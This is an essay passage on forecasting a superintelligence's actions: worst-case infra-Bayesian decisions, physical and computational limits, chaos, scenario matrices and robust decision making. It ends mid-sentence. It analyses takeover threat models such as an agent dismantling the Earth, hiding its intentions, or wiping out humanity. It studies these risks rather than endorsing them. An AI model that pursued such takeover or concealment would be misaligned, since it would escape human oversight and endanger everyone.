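An agent can't consider a hypothesis that takes more computing power to evaluate than the agent has. The real world contains the agent and much else, so the agent can't consider a complete model of it. If a superintelligence can simulate a person perfectly, that person can't simulate the superintelligence perfectly, because they would also have to simulate themselves.

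Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for this problem, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest open. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, presented it as a way to handle worlds missing from the agent's prior. In the version of Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each model M assigns to each action a a set of distributions, M(a), over what the agent might observe. A household robot could have nearly precise probabilities for how a cup will move and a wide set for how people will behave. The value of an action is its worst-case expected reward,

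f<sup>M</sup>(a) = min E<sub>μ</sub>[reward], over all μ in M(a).

The theory assumes that at least one model is true, meaning that nature always picks from that model's sets. Nature may choose differently each time and may respond to what the agent has done. This is a much weaker assumption than that the list contains an exact description of the world. Appel and Kosoy prove for certain classes of models that the agent's average reward will eventually be at least about as high as the best worst-case value of any true model. In two of these classes, the total shortfall from that value grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth.

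A betting example shows the appeal of the worst-case rule. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It asks Bob one of them, and he can refuse to bet, or bet on an answer and gain $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. Bob thinks he has an even chance, so he bets. But Omega foresees his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. He wins only if he would have been right about both, so his average result is

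¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475 dollars.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. All her bets would lose money in the worst case, so she refuses to bet. Bob could also avoid losing money by treating the question he gets as evidence that his answer is wrong, much as the dealer treated a wish to trade as evidence. Unlike Bob, Ingrid doesn't need to know how Omega chooses.

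*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for small problems with a limited number of outcomes. The agent averages over hypotheses when it has grounds for weighting them and assumes the worst case when it doesn't. In a test where part of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached, it did better in the worst case than standard learning agents. Its update rule also deals with the practical problem caused by dilation. After an observation, the agent keeps a record of the value its plan would have had if it had observed something else. In the coin example, it would still accept the bet on heads at 0.45 after hearing the report, because the plan of accepting regardless of the report was worth 0.05 in every case.

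The guarantee, however, covers only the worst-case reward. In the earlier table, maximin gives people 45 on Mars even if p is really 0.3 and the Earth would have given them 70. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that matching a true hypothesis's worst-case value is easier than matching the best choice in hindsight. A model that allows nature to do anything is certainly true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The proofs concern repeated decisions, whereas a superintelligence's first decisive act might leave no later decisions to make. Appel and Kosoy's method is also too slow to compute for most practical purposes.

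### Does a range from 0 to 1 say anything?

A range from 0 to 1 is coherent, but no result could count against it. As a guide to decisions, it rules out only options that are worse than some alternative however likely the event is. A forecaster with such ranges can still make some comparisons, because every distribution in the forecaster's set makes "the agent dismantles the Earth" at least as probable as "the agent dismantles the Earth by digging". Even narrower ranges are awkward to check against results. A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report what they believe, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no numerical score for ranges can have this property.

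A forecaster who starts with the full range from 0% to 100% also cannot learn from evidence. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much better it predicted the evidence than its rival did, and odds that run from zero to infinity still do so after being multiplied by 1,000. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that it is a widespread problem for this approach. By contrast, if the range starts at 1% to 99%, evidence that favours the hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 raises the lower end to 91%. But the forecaster then has to defend the 1%, which already implies that the hypothesis isn't negligible.

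The forecast of an outcome can have a narrower range than the forecast of the goals behind it. With the figures that Ann, Ben and Cat agreed on, the chance that the agent dismantles the Earth is between 1% and 90%, however likely each goal is. Evidence that it is at most 20% likely to want digits of π, the goal behind the 90%, would lower the upper end to 22%, because the rest could at worst belong to the small task, with its 5%:

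0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%.

To justify that 20%, people would need evidence whose probability they could bound, at least roughly, under each goal. Tests that a digit-seeking agent would usually fail could provide such evidence. An assurance from the agent would not help if people had no idea whether the agent was honest.

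## Limits drawn from physics and mathematics

Evidence about an agent's goals can narrow a range of probabilities, and so can an argument that some actions are impossible whatever the goal. Such a bounding argument starts from a premise, often a law of physics, and shows that certain actions would violate it, which rules out those actions and no others.

Suppose people want to know whether a superintelligence could take the Earth apart within a century. Gravity holds the planet together, and moving all of its matter far away takes at least

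U = 3GM² / 5R ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules,

where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. (The formula treats the Earth as equally dense throughout, and the real figure is about a tenth higher.) The sunlight that falls on the Earth supplies about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules a second, so an agent with no other source of energy would need about 41 million years.

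Conservation of energy rules out dismantling the Earth within a century using only the sunlight that reaches it. But the agent could first build collectors around the Sun, whose whole output of 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules a second would supply enough energy in about a week. It could also get energy by fusing hydrogen, or leave the Earth alone. Conservation of energy is no reason to expect one of these rather than another.

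### Upper limits

Several physical laws limit every agent. The best known is that nothing travels faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so an agent on Earth would need at least 4.2 years to affect anything there and at least another 4.2 years to learn what happened.

Physical law also limits computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, put this minimum at 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature. At that minimum, the Sun's entire power output would be enough to erase about 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits a second.

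The Bekenstein bound, used earlier to show that a region has a finite number of states, also limits how much information matter can store. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out the same case in more detail and arrived at about 10<sup>31</sup> bits, a hundred billion times fewer, for a computer that would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. The two figures can both be right because an upper limit need not be reachable.

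| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reached in time t | at most ct | 100 light years in a century |
| Energy to erase one bit | at least kT ln 2 | 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a second from the Sun's output at 300 K |
| Bits stored with energy E in radius R | at most 2πER / (ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> for a kilogram in a litre |
| Operations per second with energy E | at most 2E / πħ | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> for a kilogram |

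In the table, c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and the energy of a kilogram is the total energy equivalent to its mass.

Existing machines are far from these limits. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Landauer's limit for the same token is about 3.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules, so machines could become about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times more efficient before reaching it. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never discards any, and can therefore run backwards, could in principle avoid almost all of this energy use. An agent that kept its machines at 3 K would also get a hundred times as many erasures from each joule as it would at 300 K. The figure of 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> a second is therefore a limit on erasures at one temperature,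 not on how much a superintelligence could think.

### Lower limits

People can also set a lower bound on what an agent could do. They can do this through what the engineer Eric Drexler called exploratory engineering, which means designing something that nobody can build yet, using only well-tested science and leaving generous margins for error. The design is meant to show that some machine of this kind could work, even if nobody ever builds that particular one.

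Spaceflight is a good example. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation,

Δv = u × ln(m<sub>0</sub> / m<sub>1</sub>),

which gives a rocket's change in speed from the speed of its exhaust, u, and its mass before and after burning its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the rocket has to start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. That is hard but not absurd, and anyone who understood the equation could see that orbit was within reach of chemical fuel, 54 years before the first satellite. The equation did not show who would go, or when, or why.

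In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg applied this kind of reasoning to spreading between galaxies. They proposed taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun and using the energy to launch self-copying probes at other galaxies. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković summarise the earlier paper as showing that one solar system's resources are enough to send probes to effectively every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe.

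The six hours is roughly the time the Sun would take to supply the energy for the launches. It emits about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules in that time, and accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. That is enough to launch about 600 billion tonnes at that speed with perfect efficiency, or 6 billion tonnes with 1% efficiency. This wide margin is the main strength of the argument, because the designers could be badly wrong about the machinery and still be right that the Sun supplies enough energy.

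Energy is only one requirement. The probes would also have to slow down, survive the journey and copy themselves on arrival, and nobody has built a machine that can do this. A lower limit based on such a design is only as reliable as the design's least-tested step. Drexler's designs for machines that assemble things molecule by molecule raised a similar problem. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the chemistry would not work as Drexler described, and the two never agreed.

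A lower limit helps a forecaster estimate P(O | G), the chance that an agent achieves an outcome if it wants it. Armstrong and Sandberg's work is a reason to raise that estimate for spreading through space, but it does not affect the chance that an agent wants to spread.

### Chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that an agent with any amount of intelligence, memory and computing power, but still bound by physical law, would be little better than humans at some tasks. For example, it could barely improve on human play at noughts and crosses, which is already almost perfect, and neither humans nor the agent could predict a chaotic system well far ahead.

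In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. In one calculation for a pinball machine, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 collisions, roughly the width of the ball. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four collisions, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure position and speed together.

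Heninger and Johnson's larger example is the weather. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less well than the historical averages for the place and season. Averages are often predictable, although in some systems they change chaotically too. Heninger and Johnson also report that single neurons can behave chaotically, and suggest that some human behaviour may be unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether chaos in neurons makes a person's behaviour chaotic.

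Critics answer that if chaos kept an agent from achieving its goals, humans could not plan successfully either, yet they do. An agent can also avoid the chaotic parts of a problem or change them. A good pinball player stops the ball on a flipper before aiming. Vibrating a pendulum's pivot fast enough holds the pendulum upright, when it would otherwise fall at once. An agent that can correct a system's course often needs to predict it only until the next correction.

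This reply is convincing for outcomes. Chaos rules out a plan that depends on knowing today whether it will rain on a certain field a year from now, but a superintelligence could still keep the field dry by putting a roof over it. A forecaster can therefore use chaos to rule out some long plans that allow no corrections, but usually not the goals behind them, because there is another way to reach those goals.

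### A sound law and a faulty argument

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković used thermodynamics to argue that advanced civilisations would probably sleep, which went further than listing what is possible. They called this the aestivation hypothesis. Aestivation means spending a hot summer asleep.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to the temperature at which the heat is released. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible will use reversible computers, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The coldest place to release heat nearly everywhere is the sky, where the radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 K. As the universe expands, that temperature will fall for about 1.4 trillion years and then stay at about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K. A joule used then could erase about 10<sup>30</sup>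 times as many bits as a joule used now, so the civilisation should gather its resources early and wait to use them.

Two years later, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found the mistake. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the sky. It can go into any matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the flow of heat from one to the other can erase bits and put their entropy into the cold rock, until the rocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

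N = (S<sub>max</sub> − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the entropy of the rocks at the start and S<sub>max</sub> is the most they can hold. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

A civilisation does gain by waiting once everything it can reach has settled to one temperature and only the cooling sky is left to exploit. For matter at 3 K under a sky that cools to 0.3 K, Bennett and colleagues' model gives a civilisation that waits until the end about two and a half times as many erasures as one that uses the temperature difference twice, when the sky reaches 1.5 K and again at 0.3 K. But today's universe is full of hot stars and cold planets. Even after these ran out, the civilisation could build insulated boxes, trap some of the radiation in them and use each box as another cold rock.

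Landauer's principle is correct, but the argument failed because it relied on an assumption about where heat can go, which three specialists had not noticed they were making. Bennett and colleagues write that Sandberg confirmed they had summarised his argument fairly. The original argument gave a civilisation a reason to be quiet, but the corrected version gives it a reason to take control of as much matter as it can, without delay.

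### Limits on computation

Mathematical limits seem more reliable, because a proof does not depend on measurements. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's Singularity, Nielsen gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of how its parts are connected. He wrote that researchers had proved that no classical or quantum computer could solve it efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length.

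Nielsen was right about classical computers. The time hierarchy theorem shows that deterministic machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time, so some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient solution. Succinct Circuit Value is among the hardest problems in this exponential-time class, and an efficient solution to it would give one to all the others, so it has no efficient classical solution. The theorem does not cover quantum computers. A classical computer can simulate an efficient quantum algorithm with a modest amount of memory, though the simulation may take very long. An efficient quantum solution to Succinct Circuit Value would therefore mean that classical computers could solve every exponential-time problem with modest memory. Few experts would expect that, but the theorem does not rule it out. In 1998 the quantum half of Nielsen's claim was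 widely believed but not proved.

Another widely shared belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which every condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "invite Ali, or invite Bea, or leave out Carl". With n possible guests there are 2<sup>n</sup> guest lists, and the puzzle is to find out whether any of them meets all the conditions. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method takes a time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

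On 16 October, an AI model at Anthropic, working without human input, found a faster method for solving 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the method with a computer-checked proof. A model at OpenAI independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(n / √log n). The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

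The gain is small because, ignoring constant factors, the square root does not reach 10 until there are about 10<sup>43</sup> guests. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables or conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that Anthropic's approach gives no gain on general puzzles with fewer than about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle of either size.

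Someone who had used the hypothesis to argue that a superintelligence could not solve large 3-SAT puzzles would have lost that premise, though so far nothing has refuted the conclusion. The hypothesis never supported the conclusion very well, because it described how fast the solving time grows as puzzles get larger, which is compatible with a fast method for every puzzle of up to, say, a million variables. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add in *From AGI to ASI* that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do much better in practice.

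Some supposed limits that relied on the hypothesis have already been overturned. The Cluster Editing problem is to add or remove at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups, with everyone linked to everyone else in their own group and to nobody outside it. Two researchers conjectured that some method solves the problem in time that grows less than exponentially with k. Others showed that no such method exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves that one does.

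Many other results may survive in a weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show how to rebuild much of the theory on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of about 2 to the power n<sup>0.99</sup>, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to refute this, since n / √log n eventually exceeds n<sup>0.99</sup>. The hypothesis is still a conjecture, though, so a forecaster who switches to it is again relying on an unproven assumption.

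Some limits are proved and do not depend on unproven conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Examples are the time hierarchy theorem and Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A superintelligence could get around these limits only by solving an easier problem that serves its purpose equally well.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had published a way to allow for such failures in 2010, seven years before the aestivation paper. They were writing about risks such as the remote possibility that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, they wrote, that is its probability only if the calculation is right. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

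P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument gives an action a probability of one in a billion. The formula then gives results like these:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Chance of the action if it is not | Overall chance of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.9999% | 50% | about 1 in 2 million |

In every row, nearly all the probability comes from the chance that somebody made a mistake, and the one in a billion adds almost nothing. The retraction rate for published scientific papers gives a very rough estimate of that chance.

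The formula also shows why the aestivation argument should not have persuaded anyone completely. Suppose a reader in 2018 thought the argument was 90% likely to be sound. For a civilisation that wanted to maximise computation, the reader put the chance of using most of its energy early at 1% if the argument was sound and 80% if it was not. The overall chance was then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 9%, nine times what the argument alone implied.

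The middle column of the table deserves more attention when the subject is a superintelligence. Even if the safety argument for a collider is flawed, a disaster is still improbable, because a collider has no goal of destroying the Earth. But an agent that wants to do something will probably go ahead if it finds a mistake in people's proof that the action is impossible. For actions the agent has a strong reason to want, the chance of the action if the argument fails could be close to the chance that the agent has that goal.

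Some limits are still less doubtful than others. Physicists have tested the speed of light as a limit in many ways, and several independent arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The aestivation hypothesis relied on a single chain of reasoning, and nobody could test its conclusion in a laboratory. P(X | not A) often has no better basis than the forecasts the formula is meant to correct, so the formula can show that a tiny probability is unjustified but not what the probability should be.

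### The evidence of an empty sky

Observations might indicate what is possible where arguments cannot. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody has seen other civilisations if they exist. Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes the question harder, because if one solar system has enough resources to reach millions of others, a single early civilisation could have filled a large region. Sandberg and colleagues note that a head start of a billion years is plausible given when planets formed, and would give a civilisation ample time to dominate the galaxies around ours. One answer they mention is that technology has a low ceiling, so nobody can spread very far, however intelligent they are.

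If spreading through space is impossible, the sky is certain to look empty. How strongly an empty sky supports this low ceiling on a superintelligence's abilities depends on how likely the sky was to look empty even if spreading is possible. Someone who starts with a 10% credence that spreading is impossible should stay close to 10% if an empty sky was almost certain either way, and should become more confident the less likely it was if spreading is possible.

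| Chance of an empty sky if spreading is possible | Credence in a low ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 99% | 10% |

Nobody knows how rare intelligent life is. If civilisations are common and most of them expand, the first row is about right and the empty sky is strong evidence about technology. If intelligent life is extremely rare, the last row is closer and the empty sky is almost no evidence.

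There are also two reasons people might see nothing even in a universe with many expanding civilisations. People could only have evolved on a planet that nobody had already taken over. And if a civilisation one million light years away expands at 99% of the speed of light, its first probes arrive about 10,000 years after the light from their launch, which leaves little time to notice them coming. Both points make an empty sky less surprising and move the answer towards the last row.

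Bennett and colleagues' correction weakens another explanation, that civilisations are sleeping. A civilisation saving energy for later would have reason to stop stars from wasting it, yet we see stars shining in every direction.

The empty sky suggests that no superintelligence has visibly expanded in the part of the universe people can see clearly. To estimate how often such agents expand, a forecaster must also know how many could have done so. If a million could have, the absence of expansion is strong evidence that such agents do not expand, but if none could have, it is no evidence of how they behave.

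### Choosing among permitted actions

Genewein and colleagues list limits on a superintelligence, including the speed of light, limits on computation, and the fact that some experiments cannot be sped up. For example, if nobody can simulate the human body well enough, finding out whether a drug still works after ten years takes ten years. They conclude that these limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the climate. The general limits are well understood, but these tasks depend on details of biology and engineering that the limits do not cover.

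Ruling out an option also doesn't establish how likely the others are. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an agent's first act will be to dismantle Mercury, 30% that it will be to dismantle the Earth, and 20% that it will be to send a message faster than light. Relativity rules out the third option, so the forecaster would naturally scale the others up to 62.5% and 37.5%. This keeps the original 5 to 3 ratio between them, which relativity does nothing to justify.

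A physical limit can help predict an agent's choice when the agent's goal would bring it close to that limit. An agent that wants as many digits of π as possible would eventually care about every erasure, so Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at a given temperature, is relevant to where it puts its machines and how cold it keeps them. An agent with one small task to finish would never come near the limit. Sandberg and colleagues could draw a forecast from thermodynamics only because they assumed that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and more computation. Without an assumption of that kind, we can use physics to calculate what each option requires, but not how much the agent would be willing to use. For example, taking Mercury apart requires about 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, or less than 80 minutes of the Sun's output, but whether an agent would use that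 energy depends on what it wants Mercury for.

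## Scenarios and plans that do not need probabilities

People who cannot say how likely a superintelligence is to have a particular goal can still describe several goals it might have and ask how well a plan would work under each. Planners call these descriptions scenarios, meaning internally consistent accounts of how events could unfold, with or without probabilities.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the method famous in the 1950s and 1960s by writing out ways a nuclear war might begin. The oil company Shell adopted it around 1970. In one of Shell's scenarios, oil-producing countries restricted supply and raised prices, so its managers had thought about such a crisis before the 1973 one happened. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because planners who describe several futures will often include one that resembles what happens.

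A planning group usually starts from a decision and looks for the questions that matter most to it and are hardest to answer. The group writes a consistent account of each combination of answers and looks for plans that work tolerably well in all of them. Mitchell Porter proposed a version of this in the 1998 exchange about Vinge's Singularity. He suggested collecting every scenario anyone had put forward, including those with no Singularity, and finding the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes an axis of a "scenario matrix". An empty cell represents a future that nobody has described. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells, so planners often keep only two questions.

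For a superintelligence, the two questions might be whether its goal ever lets it stop and whether it has rivals of similar ability.

| | No rivals | Rivals of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| A goal with no end | Quarry: the agent uses the Earth and then the other planets as raw material | Auction: several agents divide the solar system by bargaining, and people keep what some agent will protect |
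| A goal it can finish | Errand: the agent does one task, lets nobody interrupt it, and stops | Crowd: many agents do small tasks and mostly leave one another alone |

Writing the accounts can expose mistakes. A first draft of Quarry might have the agent hiding its intentions for decades. But an agent nobody can stop has no reason to hide them, so the writer has to drop the secrecy or give the agent something to fear. The four cells cover every case, since an agent either has such rivals or doesn't, but the four stories leave some out. For example, the agents in Auction could just as well have gone to war.

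### The emissions scenarios of 2000

Climate scientists have long disagreed about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. Six modelling teams developed them from four "storylines", which differ mainly in whether the world puts economic growth or the environment first, and whether it becomes more global or more regional. The IPCC's *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines and Scenario Families* describes all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The IPCC also warned readers against constructing a "best-estimate" scenario, or judging how likely a result was by how many scenarios produced it. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, and therefore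 on choices that people had not yet made.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely the outcomes are, and that if experts do not provide probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

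Schneider was soon proved right about the users. Later that July, climate scientists who needed probabilities for their projections of warming noted that the IPCC had given none, and treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely. As usual, the probabilities that equal weighting gives depend on how the possibilities are grouped. One of the four storylines, A1, has three groups of scenarios, and the others have one each. A1 therefore has a probability of 1/2 if the six groups are weighted equally, but 1/4 if the four storylines are.

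People assign probabilities to elections, so the appeal to human choice is not a strong reason for refusing to give them. A better reason is that a forecast of emissions may change what its readers do, and those readers include the people who will decide how much to emit. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, concluded that behaviour that responds to information in this way is "largely intractable" for prediction. They saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. Scientists can estimate how likely a certain amount of warming is if emissions follow a given path, without saying how likely the path is. Ann, Ben and Cat, who disagreed only about a superintelligence's goals, could likewise estimate how likely an action is if it has a given goal, without saying how likely the goal is.

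Researchers have since moved towards Schneider's position. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, used experts' subjective judgments to compare scenarios. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions that climate models assume with those in probabilistic simulations of the economy and energy use. It finds that SSP5-8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions, is unlikely for the second half of this century. These researchers had decades of data on emissions and energy. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligences, so the change in climate research gives little reason to expect good probabilities for the cells of a matrix like the one above.

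### Vivid stories

Scenarios affect what people think is likely, even without probabilities. M. Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued in 2008 that a detailed storyline makes one future easier to imagine and others harder, so readers become too confident that events will stay within a narrow range.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found a related error, the conjunction effect. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although

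P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

for any A and B. An invasion gives the two countries a reason to break off relations, so the longer story is easier to believe even though it is less likely to come true.

Similarly, "the agent takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors, which power a fleet of probes" may seem more convincing than "the agent takes Mercury apart". Planners can partly guard against this by starting from an outcome and listing as many routes to it as they can. They should still expect to miss routes that only a superintelligence would think of.

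### Plans that hold up

A planning group can think through four scenarios by hand. In a 2003 book for RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described robust decision making, a method that uses computers to examine far more scenarios. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) connects this method with the IPCC dispute and contrasts it with "predict-then-act", in which experts first agree on probabilities and then rank the policies by expected utility.

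Robust decision making starts from the available policies. A computer generates a large set of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one policy. Analysts look for a policy that does well compared with the alternatives across most of the set, then search for scenarios where it does badly and for ways to hedge against them that take few resources. They ask only at the end how likely those bad scenarios would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

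Suppose a government must decide how long to test a superintelligence before anyone switches it on. The table gives made-up values, out of 100, for how well each plan would turn out for people in each scenario. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, which is the best value any plan has in that scenario minus this plan's value.

| Plan | Quarry | Auction | Errand | Crowd | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
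| Build at once | 0 (60) | 20 (40) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 60 |
| Test for one year | 45 (15) | 50 (10) | 90 (10) | 85 (15) | 15 |
| Test for ten years | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 70 (30) | 60 (40) | 40 |

In Quarry, testing might reveal the agent's goal in time. In Errand and Crowd, it mostly delays the benefits. Testing for one year does nearly as well as the best plan in every scenario, though it is never the best itself.

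Suppose the government thinks Quarry and Auction are equally likely, and Errand and Crowd are equally likely. The compromise then has the highest expected value if the two milder scenarios, Errand and Crowd, have a combined probability between about 36% and 75%. Above that range, building at once is best, and below it, testing for ten years is best. People who put the probability at 40% and 70% can therefore agree on the compromise. Lempert and colleagues report a similar result from a climate study, in which the best near-term policy depended on the chances of severe damage and of a highly variable climate, but hardly at all on the other uncertainties in the analysis.

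This is an advantage over asking experts for a forecast first, because it shows which disagreements matter. But the answer depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose someone adds a fifth, in which a careless rival is only months behind and any pause lets the rival finish first. If building at once is worth 80 there and both kinds of testing are worth 10, the largest regret is 60 for building at once and 70 for either kind of testing, so building at once goes from looking worst to looking best.

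Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts make subjective choices about which models, ranges and policies to include. They want critics to ask what plausible possibilities an analysis has neglected. They also say that predict-then-act is probably more useful where people have few opportunities to hedge against several dangers at once. That exception matters here because a government can change its climate policy when new evidence arrives, but people may have no policy left to change once a dominant superintelligence exists. In that case, they would have to do most of their hedging beforehand.

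### What is consistent with what people know

The philosopher Gregor Betz has studied possibilistic prediction, in which forecasters call an outcome possible if it is consistent with what people know, and make no claim about how likely it is. He pointed out a dilemma for forecasters who want to include the worst case. If they list only the outcomes they have shown to be consistent with their knowledge, they may leave out real dangers. If they list every outcome they have not shown to be inconsistent with it, the list may be too long to use. Betz recommended keeping the outcomes shown to be possible separate from those that have only not been ruled out.

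This distinction is useful when reasoning about a superintelligence. Physics rules out sending a message faster than light. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes to other galaxies is an unverified possibility, because nobody has shown that the probes could work. Most of what people imagine such an agent doing is also unverified, and the list of such possibilities is very long when physics is the only limit.

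*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, introduces a method that replaces "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, with two numbers. These are belief, the share of the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility, the share that does not contradict it. If 20% of the weight of evidence supports the claim that an agent would dismantle the Earth, 30% contradicts it, and 50% does neither, the claim has a belief of 20% and a plausibility of 70%. Giving both numbers is more honest than giving a single figure, but somebody still has to weigh the evidence, which is as hard as choosing the ends of a range of probabilities.

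### One long story or four short ones

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company uses AI systems to speed up its own research until the systems far exceed human ability. The story has two endings. In one, the company races against China and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control. The detail lets critics point to the exact step they find implausible. It also invites the conjunction effect, because each step can look reasonable even though the precise sequence of events has almost no chance of happening.

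Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, use broad categories instead, and multiply probabilities across them. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and describe four ways. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", powerful systems emerge but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In "oversight", people reliably detect and disable the systems that want to. Calling these T, C, A and O, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

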